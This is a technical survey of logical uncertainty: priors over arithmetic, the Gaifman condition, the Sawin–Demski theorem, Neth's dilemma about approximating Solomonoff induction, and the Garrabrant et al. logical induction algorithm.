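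Tarski's theorem implies that every *arithmetically definable* prior gives the set of all arithmetical truths a joint probability of zero. A prior is arithmetically definable if some formula of arithmetic expresses the relation "the probability of X is greater than the fraction q". This includes all limit-computable priors and trimmed M. The derivation follows.

Suppose a definable prior gave this set a joint probability c above zero. Some conjunction T of finitely many truths would then have P(T) less than 4c/3. As in the earlier proof for computable priors, P(X given T) would be above 3/4 for every true sentence X and below 1/4 for every false one. The formula "P(X and T) is greater than half of P(T)" would therefore hold for exactly the true sentences. Tarski's theorem rules out such a formula, so c must be zero.

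An informant who knows all the truths of arithmetic can therefore defeat the oracle mixture. Let A be a true sentence whose initial probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The informant reports "if A then t" for one truth t after another. The reports are all compatible with A being false, and they drive the probability of A to zero.

The informant needs a statement that arithmetic does not settle, such as "toss 7 was heads", to cause endless oscillation. Suppose we add it to the language as a new symbol and build the oracle mixture as before. Heads and tails both keep positive probability after any finite number of arithmetical truths. But the conjunction of either one with all the arithmetical truths has probability zero, so the informant can raise and lower belief in heads forever using only true conditionals.

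More powerful oracles do not help. A second oracle could determine which programs halt when they have access to the first, and so on, but any prior computable from finitely many such levels is still definable in arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir's priors avoid the problem, but no formula of arithmetic can define them over the whole language. Demski's word "uncomputable" therefore covers a hierarchy of priors, and a reasoner that can observe richer evidence needs a prior that is harder to define.

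### Neth's dilemma

Even where M works, nobody can compute it, and its predictions depend on the programming language used to define it. In most languages, "print zeros forever" is a shorter program than "print ten zeros, then ones forever". In a contrived language the first program could be longer, and a reasoner who used that language might expect a 1 after ten zeros.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by saying that the effect of the choice of computer vanishes as evidence accumulates. Different versions of M differ by at most a constant factor, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies that they merge with probability one. Defenders answer the charge of uncomputability by saying that people and machines can use computable approximations. Neth argues that this second reply undermines the first.

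(The constant factor holds for the versions of M before normalisation. It carries over to the trimmed versions, but it does not automatically carry over to Solomonoff's normalisation, which Neth uses. This is a gap in the statement of the first reply, and trimming closes it.)

By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and that sequence may differ between approximations. Suppose Alice gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to an endless run of zeros, while Bob is certain of the fair coin. If only zeros appear, Alice's odds in favour of endless zeros reach 1024:1 after ten bits and keep rising, while Bob still gives endless zeros probability zero. The largest difference between their probabilities for the same event tends to 1, and Alice gave this outcome probability 1/2 at the start. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen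 and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to such polarisation.

One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance, whereas M was attractive because it ruled out none.

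A referee suggested another response, in which a reasoner's real prior is M and the approximations are used only to calculate and report its values. Neth grants that this would work if anyone could hold an uncomputable prior, but finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. Subjective Bayesians can accept the conclusion, because the dilemma is a problem only for those who want a prior free of substantive assumptions. Neth quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who was not distressed that his theory allowed honest people to go on disagreeing.

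This is also less of a problem for them with ordinary data than with mathematics. If two approximations both give some weight to the process that produces the data, the dominance argument applies to each, and both come to predict the data accurately. They can keep disagreeing about predictions only if at least one of them leaves out the source of the data, and an approximation that includes many sources may leave out only ones that nobody will encounter. The same argument doesn't help with arithmetic, because every computable approximation gives the completions of PA probability zero.

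Putnam's construction also applies to a predictor that keeps improving its approximation of M, for example by spending twice as long on each prediction as on the one before. This schedule determines a forecast after every finite string of data, so the predictor is computable, and the construction produces a computable sequence that defeats it, even though the estimates for any fixed string would approach M's value.

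## Converging to the truth about universal statements

The beliefs of Eisenstat's reasoner converge on every stream of statements, but not necessarily to the truth. Suppose its prior gives the sentence "PA is inconsistent" a weight of 0.1. PA does not refute this sentence, so if the reasoner hears only theorems, its belief that PA is consistent never rises above 0.9. This is so even though the theorems may include, for each of the first trillion numbers, the fact that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction. One might expect belief in a universal statement to approach 1 as more and more cases are confirmed. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that a computable reasoner whose beliefs behave this way goes wrong on other statements.

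### Π1 and Π2 statements

A *Π1 statement* has the form "every number n has property F", where an algorithm can check F for any particular n. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is a Π1 statement, and so is the consistency of PA. Checking each number in turn will refute a false Π1 statement by finding a counterexample, but will run forever if the statement is true.

A *Π2 statement* has the form "for every n there is an m such that R holds of n and m", where an algorithm can check R for any given n and m. Examples are "for every n there are two primes above n that differ by 2" and "this program halts on every input". Checking cases cannot prove or refute a Π2 statement. Finding such a pair of primes above 1,000 does not show that there is one above every larger n, and a search that has found none above some n may not have gone far enough.

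A Π2 statement is false exactly when, for some n, no suitable m exists. For any given n, "no suitable m exists" is a Π1 statement, so a reasoner's attitude to Π1 statements constrains its attitude to Π2 statements.

### The Gaifman condition

The *Gaifman condition* requires the probability of a universal statement to equal the limit of the probabilities of its finite parts:

P(every n has F) = limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and ... and F(n)) as n grows.

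To see how this relates to learning, suppose a reasoner conditions on the first instances of a universal statement. Since the statement implies its instances,

P(every n has F, given F(0) to F(n)) = P(every n has F) / P(F(0) and ... and F(n)).

If the condition holds and the statement starts with a positive probability, the denominator decreases toward the numerator and belief tends to 1. If instead the statement has probability 0.3 and the denominator levels off at 0.4, belief tends to 0.75. The remaining 0.25 stays on the possibility that 0, 1, 2 and so on all have F but something else lacks it.

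In arithmetic, it is logically consistent for a universal statement to be false even though it holds for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. For example, some completions of PA contain "PA is inconsistent", although PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode a contradiction. Such a completion describes a number system with extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and one of these elements is the counterexample. A prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition assigns these completions probability zero.

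The condition does not help if the universal statement starts with probability 0. Laplace's rule of succession gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), which tends to 0, so "every toss is heads" has probability 0 and the condition holds. After a million heads, the rule gives a probability of about 99.9999% that the next toss is heads, but "every toss is heads" still has probability 0. If a reasoner starts with 1% on "every toss is heads" and 99% on Laplace's rule, the odds in favor of the universal statement after n heads are (n + 1):99. They are even after 98 heads and reach 99:1 after 9,800.

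### What the full condition costs

Mercier and colleagues show that if a prior satisfies the Gaifman condition and is coherent with PA, it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so there is nothing left to learn. The proof is by induction on quantifiers. PA settles every statement that an algorithm can check, so the prior is right about those. Now suppose the prior is right about each instance F(n) of "every n has F". If all the instances are true, each has probability 1, so every finite conjunction of them does too, and the Gaifman condition gives the universal statement probability 1. If some instance is false, it has probability 0, so the universal statement does too. The prior is therefore right about the universal statement, and repeating the argument shows that it is right about every sentence of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no formula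 of arithmetic can define such a prior.

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, want a prior that can confirm universal hypotheses in a much richer language. They use higher-order logic, in which functions can take other functions as arguments, because it can express everyday mathematics almost directly. Besides the Gaifman condition, they consider the principle that whatever is possible should have positive probability, which they name after Antoine Augustin Cournot.

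The strong form of this principle, which covers every sentence that is true in some model, conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, let q again be the single sentence that combines the axioms of Q, and consider "q, and some number encodes a contradiction in PA". This sentence is true in a model with extra numbers. But if the only names in the language are those of arithmetic, the Gaifman condition makes its probability the limit of the probabilities of "q, and one of the numbers up to n encodes a contradiction in PA". Q refutes each of these claims, so their probabilities are all 0, and so is the limit.

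Hutter and colleagues therefore weaken the principle to cover only *separating* models, where any two functions that the language can describe, if they differ, differ on something the language can name. They prove that some priors meet both this weaker principle and the Gaifman condition. One can build such a prior by listing the sentences that hold in some separating model, choosing such a model for each sentence, and mixing the chosen models, with the k-th given a weight of 2^-k and the weights scaled to sum to 1.

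No algorithm can approximate such a prior for all sentences, even by successive guesses. The sentence q is true of the ordinary numbers, which form a separating model, so it has positive probability. Once the reasoner conditions on q, the argument from Mercier and colleagues applies, and every truth of arithmetic gets probability 1. So the prior gives all the truths of arithmetic a positive joint probability, which no arithmetically definable prior can do. Hutter and colleagues discuss approximating their theory in reasoning agents, but any such approximation must omit part of the prior.

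### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Sawin and Demski required much less, only that their reasoner become certain of true Π1 statements. According to *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), this requirement and some plausible coherence properties together force arbitrarily low limiting probabilities on some short true Π2 statements. The theorem came out of a July 2013 workshop at MIRI, which released the technical report in December 2014.

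The following proof is a reconstruction. It applies to any algorithm that assigns a fraction between 0 and 1 to every sentence at each of the stages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Call that fraction the algorithm's belief in the sentence at that stage. The proof needs two assumptions:

- Belief in every true Π1 statement tends to 1.
- If a Π1 statement says that a Π2 statement fails for a particular n, the beliefs in the two add up to at most 1, apart from an error that tends to zero.

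Now let S be this sentence:

For every positive integer n, there is a stage m ≥ n at which belief in this very sentence is below 1/n.

Gödel's methods make the self-reference possible by letting a sentence contain instructions for writing out its own text. S is a Π2 statement because anyone can run the algorithm to stage m and check the result.

Suppose S is false. Then for some n, the statement "from stage n on, belief in S is always at least 1/n" is true. This is a Π1 statement, so belief in it tends to 1. Since it implies that S is false, belief in S must tend to 0. But then belief in S falls below 1/n at some later stage, which contradicts the statement.

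S is therefore true, which means that belief in S gets arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily late stages, so if it converges, it converges to 0.

For example, suppose belief in S has settled at 0.3, which is below 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but not below 1/4. Each further stage at 0.3 confirms another instance of the statement "from stage 4 on, belief in S is always at least 1/4". The reasoner has to become confident of this statement, which pushes belief in S below 1/4 and so refutes the statement. The same then happens with 1/5, 1/6 and so on.

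S is also short, because it consists of the algorithm's text and a fixed amount of logical machinery. A reasoner with a simple program is therefore wrong about a simple sentence.

Self-reference makes the proof quick, but the failure extends to more ordinary sentences, such as "program p halts on every input". Suppose that beliefs settle. If one of these sentences is false, then p runs forever on some input. That fact is a true Π1 statement, so belief in "p halts on every input" tends to 0. Now suppose that belief in all but finitely many of the true sentences settled at 1% or more. With a halting oracle, one could compute the limits accurately enough to tell 0 from 1%, look up the finitely many exceptions in a table, and so determine which programs halt on every input. By a standard theorem, a halting oracle is not enough to determine this. Therefore, for infinitely many programs that halt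 on every input, belief that they do so settles below 1%. The same holds for any other positive threshold.

### How this differs from trolling

This result does not depend on the order in which theorems are presented, whereas trolling requires someone, or at least an unlucky proof search, to present them in a harmful order. It holds even if the reasoner checks every instance of every Π1 statement in the most natural sequence and tracks its own beliefs in S at every stage. The proof also does not assume that the reasoner conditions on anything, so it covers betting markets, votes among experts, and any other rule a program can follow.

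The theorem therefore applies to priors that are safe from trolling, such as the limit-computable mixtures of completions of PA. An algorithm's successive guesses at the values of such a mixture are a computable process of the kind just described, so the mixture must either fail to become certain of some true Π1 statement or give some true Π2 statement probability 0.

The kind of failure is different too. An adversary makes belief in an undecidable sentence swing, and an observer who watches long enough can notice the swings. But belief in S may sink steadily to 0, just as it would if S were false.

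### Coherence with PA makes the requirement impossible

A crude rule satisfies both assumptions of the proof. At stage s, it assigns a Π1 statement a belief of 1 − 1/s if the first s instances hold and 0 otherwise, and it assigns every other Π2 statement a belief of 0. Its beliefs converge to the truth for every Π1 statement but stay at 0 for every other true Π2 statement.

A less crude reasoner would also respect the rest of PA's logic in the limit, but no computable process can do this if its belief in each sentence converges and tends to 1 for every true Π1 statement. The derivation below repeats the earlier inseparability proof one level up in the arithmetical hierarchy.

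Let P be the limiting beliefs, and suppose they are coherent with PA. For any program M that may consult a halting oracle, let y(M) be the sentence "M, run on its own text, outputs yes". If y(M) is true, it can be checked from a finite record of the run, except for the oracle's reports that certain programs never halt, which are Π1 statements. So y(M) follows from a true Π1 statement about a particular record, and P gives y(M) probability 1. If M outputs "no", the sentence saying so has probability 1 for the same reason. PA proves that M cannot output both, so y(M) then has probability 0.

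P is limit-computable, so a program with a halting oracle can approximate its values to any accuracy. Let D be a program with this oracle that takes the text of M, applies the tolerant comparison to P(y(M)), and outputs "no" if the result is "high" and "yes" if it is "low". D always halts. Suppose D outputs "no" when run on its own text. Then the comparison must have rated P(y(D)) "high", but P(y(D)) is 0 in this case, which the comparison rates "low". The case where D outputs "yes" leads to a contradiction in the same way, so P cannot exist.

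Coherent limiting beliefs must therefore give some true Π1 statement a probability below 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a coherent probability assignment that Demski proposed in 2012 and that an algorithm can approximate. It is defined by drawing sentences at random, much like Eisenstat's prior. If the drawing starts from PA, the first sentence drawn may be "PA is inconsistent", so that sentence has a positive probability that no theorem can remove. A later variant draws random programs instead of sentences. It is also coherent and approximable, so the same derivation applies. Logical induction does not update by conditioning, but its beliefs still converge to coherent ones, and it also fails the Gaifman condition.

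### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

In an online discussion of Sawin's result, someone asked whether it was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in the 1982 paper by Gaifman and Snir. Two people who had looked at the paper thought it probably was not. One reason given was that Gaifman and Snir's priors assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth from the start, whereas Sawin's theorem concerns computable beliefs about arithmetic itself.

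The text of Theorem 3.7 supports that answer. It states that some Π2 sentence is true in at least one world but has probability 0 under every definable prior. Here a prior is definable if a formula of arithmetic gives its values for simple combinations of empirical facts. The sentence describes a series of coin tosses in which toss n is heads exactly when the n-th sentence of arithmetic is true. It does this with rules, such as that the toss for "not X" comes up opposite to the toss for X. Suppose a definable prior gave this sentence positive probability. Then an arithmetical sentence X would be true exactly when the prior gave positive probability to "the rules hold and the toss for X is heads". A formula of arithmetic could express this condition and so define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

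The sentence in Theorem 3.7 describes one record of coin tosses that nobody expects to see. By contrast, Sawin and Demski's sentence is a true statement about numbers, and every prior in Gaifman and Snir's framework gives it probability 1.

The theorems also differ in that one sentence defeats all of Gaifman and Snir's definable priors, while no single true Π2 statement could defeat every algorithm covered by the proof above. Given any such statement, one could amend the crude rule to always give it a belief of 1. The amended rule would still satisfy both assumptions, because the Π1 statements that contradict the Π2 statement are all false and belief in them falls to 0.

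However, Gaifman and Snir also prove that if the empirical symbols are all predicates, such as "toss n is heads", some limit-computable prior gives positive probability to every Π1 hypothesis that is true in some world. By the Gaifman condition, belief in any of these hypotheses tends to 1 as the reasoner observes its instances. In their setting too, a reasoner can learn every Π1 hypothesis, while some Π2 hypothesis keeps probability zero.

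### Should a reasoner become certain?

The simplest argument for the Gaifman condition is that "every" means each one. Mercier and colleagues point out that if the individuals form a sequence, "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. An empiricist may add that no uncertainty should remain after all the observations have been made. One may also argue on practical grounds that inductive logic only has to deal with the countably many things we will actually encounter.

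Permanent doubt can also lose money. If Eisenstat's reasoner keeps assigning probability 0.9 to the consistency of PA and bets at its own odds, it will pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if someone ever finds a contradiction, and it will still pay ten cents after a trillion failed searches. If PA is consistent, the reasoner loses the ten cents on every ticket.

However, a reasoner who knows only what PA proves has no proof that the extra numbers do not exist, so its doubt is consistent with everything it has learned. Even if belief in each Π1 statement tends to 1 when the statement is true and to 0 when it is false, no algorithm can compute, for every such statement, a stage after which belief stays within 1/4 of the truth. Such an algorithm could determine which programs halt, which no algorithm can do, since "this program never halts" is a Π1 statement.

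The Sawin–Demski theorem adds a more serious objection by showing that certainty about Π1 statements leads to error about Π2 statements. A program may answer every request but take longer and longer over some of them. A reasoner who readily generalises from instances treats each long wait as evidence that the program will never answer. For some such programs, the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a request will go unanswered, even though the program answers them all. Doubt about a true Π1 statement seems the lesser fault, since a reasoner who gives it probability 0.9 still considers it more likely true than false.

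The condition is much easier to meet for hypotheses about data. Given any algorithm that lists computable patterns of heads and tails, Gaifman and Snir construct a prior that gives each listed pattern positive probability and is computable for simple combinations of toss results. If one of the listed patterns is true, belief in it then tends to 1. No such prior gives positive probability to every computable pattern, by a diagonal argument like Putnam's.

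A reasoner can learn to predict the instances of a true universal statement without becoming certain of the statement itself. Suppose it gives the statement a probability of only 1/1000, treats the statement as implying each of its instances, and learns the instances in order by conditioning. By the same argument as for M on a computable sequence, it can give the next instance a probability of 1/2 or less at most nine times. Its probabilities for further instances also tend to 1. Both results hold even if the Gaifman condition fails and the probability of the universal statement converges to only 0.75.

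## Giving up conditioning: logical induction

The impossibility result applies to a reasoner who fixes a prior and then only conditions. The last way to avoid it is to keep beliefs computable and allow any logical combination as evidence, but let beliefs change in other ways, for instance because the reasoner has had more time to calculate. Garrabrant and colleagues showed in 2016 that an algorithm of this kind can settle on a probability for every sentence. Their algorithm meets a requirement on the whole history of the reasoner's beliefs, rather than replacing conditioning with another formula for updating.

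### Probabilities as prices

The requirement is based on betting. Suppose tickets on A pay a dollar if A is true and nothing otherwise, and a reasoner who gives A probability 0.4 will buy or sell them at 40 cents. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a rational person's prices should never allow a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is too strict for mathematics. A bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the reasoner doubts can buy tickets on it for less than a dollar and be certain to profit, so only a reasoner who knew every theorem would be safe.

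Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the new requirement as a weaker ban on Dutch books. It considers only bookmakers with limited computing time, and it forbids only unlimited winnings at limited risk. Making this precise takes three definitions:

- A *deductive process* is a program that adds finitely many sentences each day to a growing list. On day n it might list every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
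- A *market* is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, with a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence.
- A *trader* is a program that writes an order for each day, saying how many tickets to buy or sell. The order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so that a tiny change in a price never causes a jump in the order. The program's running time on day n must be at most some polynomial in n.

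On each day, the trader's cash and tickets have a value under every truth assignment that is compatible, by propositional logic, with the sentences listed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days and the assignments allowed on those days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader exploits.

A trader can make money on sentences that PA never decides. Suppose it buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each, for $5 in all, and the deductive process then lists "A or B". Every remaining assignment makes at least one of the two true, so the tickets are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering those prices, the trader could exploit it by repeating the purchase every day.

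### How the algorithm sets prices

For any single trader, there are prices at which its order for the day cannot gain anything. Suppose we adjust each price in a list by the size of the trader's order at those prices, raising it if the trader buys and lowering it if the trader sells, but keeping it between 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, any sentence the trader buys must already cost a dollar and any sentence it sells must already cost nothing, so neither trade can make a profit.

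This is why a trader's order has to vary continuously with the price. A sentence might state that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader who bought one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would trade at every price. If the order instead changes steadily from buying one ticket at 49 cents to selling one at 51, the trader orders nothing at 50.

The prices at the fixed point may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the day's order gains at most 2^-n dollars under every truth assignment. The trader therefore gains less than a dollar over all days combined.

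It remains to deal with all traders at once. The algorithm lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the order of any program that overruns. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on dollars, and scales down a copy's orders whenever they could lose more than its budget. Finally it adds up everyone's orders, giving the copy of the k-th trader with budget b the weight 2^-(k+b), and sets prices against this combined trader. (The k-th trader joins on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite.)

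The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader's members can never lose more than $2 in total. If one member's winnings grew without limit, the combined trader's would too. But the prices keep the combined trader's gains below $1, so no trader exploits the market.

### Why prices settle

Suppose the price of A never settled, and kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader could buy a ticket each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high. Here are three rounds:

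| Day | Price of A | Trade | Cash afterwards | Value if A is false | Value if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | buy | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.63 | sell | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.35 | buy | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 41 | 0.66 | sell | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 77 | 0.40 | buy | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 150 | 0.61 | sell | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The trader never risks more than 40 cents and gains at least 20 cents a round. It needs no information about whether A is true or will ever be proved.

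This argument needs two changes to become a proof. First, the trading rule must be continuous, so the trader can't buy at exactly 40 cents and not at 41. Instead, it starts to buy when the price drops below 45 cents and finishes by 40, then starts to sell when the price rises above 55 cents and finishes by 60. Second, the trader must never hold more than one ticket. Otherwise it might buy ten tickets before the first rise, a hundred before the second and a thousand before the third, and its possible losses would have no limit even though every round made money.

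With these changes, every share of a ticket that the trader buys costs at most 45 cents per whole ticket, and every share it sells brings at least 55. Compared with a reference price of 50 cents, each trade is at least 5 cents per ticket to the good. After any number of days, therefore,

cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (tickets bought + tickets sold).

In each full round the trader buys one ticket and sells one, which adds at least 10 cents to its wealth. If the price moved back and forth between the two levels forever, the trader's wealth would grow without bound while its losses never exceeded 50 cents, so it would exploit the market. No trader exploits a logical inductor, so the price must eventually stop doing this. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so the price converges.

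### Why the adversary fails

The trader's rule depends only on the price of A and the trader's own holdings, so the trader profits from oscillation whatever order the theorems arrive in. Garrabrant and colleagues assume only that a program generates the list of theorems and that the list is consistent in propositional logic. If it were inconsistent, no truth assignments would be left to value anyone's tickets.

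The guarantee covers an adversary who reads the prices each day before choosing the next theorem, as long as a program can make the choice. The algorithm's prices on day n depend only on the sentences listed by then, so running the adversary and the algorithm in turn produces a computable list. The adversary can still report "if A then B" for a theorem B with a low price. A reasoner who conditions would predictably multiply the odds of A by P(B given A) after that report. Logical induction has no such rule connecting the report to the new price of A. The algorithm sets the price against all the traders at once, including the one that profits from reversals.

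The construction also limits how many times the price can swing back and forth. The combined trader gains less than a dollar and its other members lose at most two, so the copy of the k-th trader with a budget of $1 can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. If the trader described above were tenth on the list, its limit would be $6,144. After day 10, the price of A could then go from below 40 cents to above 60 and back at most about 61,000 times, whatever theorems arrived. In practice the trader would come much later in the list, and each extra place doubles the bound. The bound also does not determine when the last round will happen.

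The adversary therefore cannot stop the price from converging, but may influence its limit. The definition of a logical inductor does not fix a single limit for an undecidable sentence. Eisenstat's prior, by contrast, reaches the same limit for the same statements in any order.

### What the limit looks like

If the deductive process eventually lists all theorems of PA, the limiting prices P∞ are coherent with PA, meaning that they correspond to a probability distribution over the completions of PA. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait until the theorem was listed and then buy a ticket on it every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. If PA proved that A and B could not both be true, but the price of "A or B" settled below the sum of their separate prices, a trader could profit by buying a ticket on "A or B" and selling tickets on A and B every day. Similar trades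 enforce the remaining laws of probability.

P∞ also gives every undecidable sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the price of A tended to 0 although PA did not refute A. A trader could buy one ticket when the price fell to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most a dollar, while the number of tickets it held would grow without limit. Some truth assignment that makes A true always remains possible, and under it each ticket is worth a dollar, so the trader's possible wealth has no limit. This counts as exploitation even if A is false and the tickets are worthless, because the definition requires only that unlimited gains remain possible.

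Garrabrant and colleagues extend this in two ways. First, if the shortest program that prints A has K bits and PA does not refute A, then P∞(A) is at least C × 2^-K, for a constant C that does not depend on A. Second, the limiting prices satisfy uniform non-dogmatism, which means that if a listable set of axioms is consistent with the theory the market is learning, they give all the axioms together a positive probability. A logical inductor that receives only theorems of pure logic therefore ends up giving a positive probability to all the axioms of PA together, and to all those of standard set theory too, if they are consistent.

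The limit P∞ is even better than Solomonoff's prior M at predicting data. Symbols b1, b2, b3 and so on, which the theory's axioms don't mention, can be added to the language to represent the bits of an unknown sequence. For some positive constant, P∞ assigns every finite string of bits at least that constant times its probability under M. No positive constant gives the reverse bound, because M assigns probability zero to the set of completions of PA and P∞ assigns it positive probability.

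### Why this does not contradict the impossibility result

An algorithm computes each day's prices, and the sequence of days never ends. The limit of the prices, P∞, assigns probability 1 to every theorem of PA, so no algorithm can compute it to a requested accuracy. It is only limit-computable, with the daily prices as the successive guesses. The impossibility result rules out a fixed computable assignment that respects propositional logic and converges under conditioning in every order, and neither the daily prices nor their limit is such an assignment.

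Each day's prices are computable, but the reasoner does not treat them as a prior and update only by conditioning from then on. On any given day, the algorithm described above assigns price 0 to all but finitely many sentences, and so to most theorems. If the reasoner stopped revising on day 1,000, extended that day's prices to a computable, propositionally coherent prior, and only conditioned afterwards, the theorems would again have a joint probability of zero.

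A reasoner can still use conditioning if it also keeps revising its probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues start with a logical inductor for a weak theory and an efficiently computable list of further axioms consistent with that theory. On day n they condition that day's prices on the first n axioms. The result is a logical inductor for the larger theory, so it converges. Each day the reasoner conditions on more axioms, but it starts from that day's new prices. If the probability of the first n axioms sank towards zero, as it does with a fixed computable prior, traders would already have been buying tickets on them at low prices.

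The limit of the logical inductor for pure logic could serve as a prior. It gives the theorems of PA a positive joint probability, so conditioning on them makes beliefs converge whatever order they arrive in, just as with the mixture built from a halting oracle. However, this limit is uncomputable. The algorithm approaches such a prior through a process that is itself well behaved.

### Learning before the proofs arrive

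A reasoner could make its probabilities converge simply by giving every sentence probability 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards. A logical inductor must do better, because traders can profit from patterns that its probabilities miss.

Suppose an efficient program writes down one theorem each day, and the proofs become very long. The market's price for the n-th theorem on day n then tends to 1, even if the proof is another million days away. Otherwise a trader could buy a ticket whenever the price was, say, below 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy again. It would gain at least 10 cents each time and never have more than a dollar at stake.

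For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and PA can prove this for each particular input by tracing the program's steps, but cannot prove it for all inputs at once. The probability that the market gives on day n to the n-th output being 0, 1 or 2 still approaches 1 as n grows, even though there has not been time to run the program on that input. Similarly, if the digits of π look random to every efficient trader, the market's probability for "the n-th digit is a 7" settles near 10%.

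A logical inductor learns such patterns, which Eisenstat's reasoner could not, and still converges on every list. This is consistent with Demski's result about filtered evidence, which concerns a listener whose beliefs at one moment already give a high probability to everything a trusted speaker will ever claim. The market gives a high price to the n-th theorem by day n, but on any particular day it may be wrong about almost all the later ones, so no single day's prices separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

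### What it costs

No algorithm can name, for every sentence A and every margin ε, a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. Suppose one could. We could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of A and one for a margin ε and a day after the one named for it on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If A is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it is not, its limiting price is below 1, so the second must succeed. Together the searches would decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do.

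The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, because it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for prices by brute force. It cannot concentrate on a question that matters, such as a conjecture someone needs to rely on tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as a theoretical standard, comparable to Solomonoff's, rather than a practical method.

On any given day, the prices may violate the laws of probability. On day 17, "A and B" might cost 12 cents and B only 1 cent, and dividing the first price by the second would give A a probability of 1,200% conditional on B. The definition even allows gross errors on particular days. If every price a logical inductor sets on day 23 is changed to zero, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make unlimited money from finitely many bad days. Eisenstat's bounds, by contrast, hold after every statement.

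The limiting probabilities don't have to match the truth either. As with Eisenstat's prior, the false sentence "PA is inconsistent" keeps a positive probability. For each n, the sentence "The number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction" is a theorem and easy to write down, so its price on day n tends to 1 as n grows, while the price of the universal statement settles below 1. Logical inductors therefore fail the Gaifman condition, but they also avoid the certainty about Π1 statements that the Sawin–Demski theorem depends on.

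### Must rational beliefs settle?

Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can have beliefs that settle. Demski's essay on radical probabilism makes the stronger claim that rational beliefs must settle. Radical probabilism comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Brian Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* describes it as a form of fallibilism that puts degrees of belief at the centre of epistemology. On this view, experience need not make any statement certain. For example, seeing a piece of cloth in poor light may do no more than raise someone's probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7, so conditioning on "the cloth is green" would overstate what they learned.

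This leaves a great deal of freedom, because any change of belief can be represented as conditioning on some extra evidence chosen to fit, unless a probability rises from zero. A radical probabilist therefore needs another way to tell good changes from bad ones, and Demski uses bets. If a reasoner's belief in A swung up and down forever, a bookmaker could buy tickets on A when the price was low and sell them when it was high. Demski concludes that a rational reasoner's beliefs must converge.

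A reader asked which bookmakers count. If every computable bookmaker counts, one with far more computing power could work out how the reasoner operates and exploit it, so no computable reasoner would be rational. Demski answered that logical induction gives the most general standard, which requires only that no polynomial-time bookmaker can make arbitrarily large gains. The bookmaker who buys at a low price may be left with a losing ticket, but its presence still forces beliefs to converge.

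Outside logical induction, the traditional standard requires the bookmaker to be certain of a profit. The bookmaker may know the reasoner's present beliefs, but not the facts or the reasoner's future beliefs. Someone who has bought a ticket at 40 cents can't be certain that the price will ever reach 60. Demski accepted that the argument fails by this standard and pointed to Sandy Zabell's *It All Adds Up* for a different proof of convergence, but admitted not having worked through the details.

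Another reader later returned to the point, saying that the argument seemed to need either logical induction or a reasoner who knew its own beliefs would oscillate, and that an orthodox Bayesian with that knowledge could avoid oscillating too. The reader also asked how a generalisation of Bayesianism could guarantee something that Bayesianism does not. Demski conceded the inconsistency and called radical probabilism "mostly a generalization", with some added conditions of rationality.

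Faced with a fair coin, the reasoner with two coin hypotheses is rational by the traditional standard but irrational by the standard of logical induction. It conditions correctly, obeys every law of probability and accepts no bet that is certain to lose, so it meets the traditional standard. It fails the standard of logical induction because a trader can profit from its prices forever. A ticket on the hypothesis that the coin favours heads costs 50 cents when heads and tails are level, 67 cents when heads lead by one and 33 cents when tails lead by one, so a trader who buys at 33 cents and sells at 67 gains about 33 cents a round.

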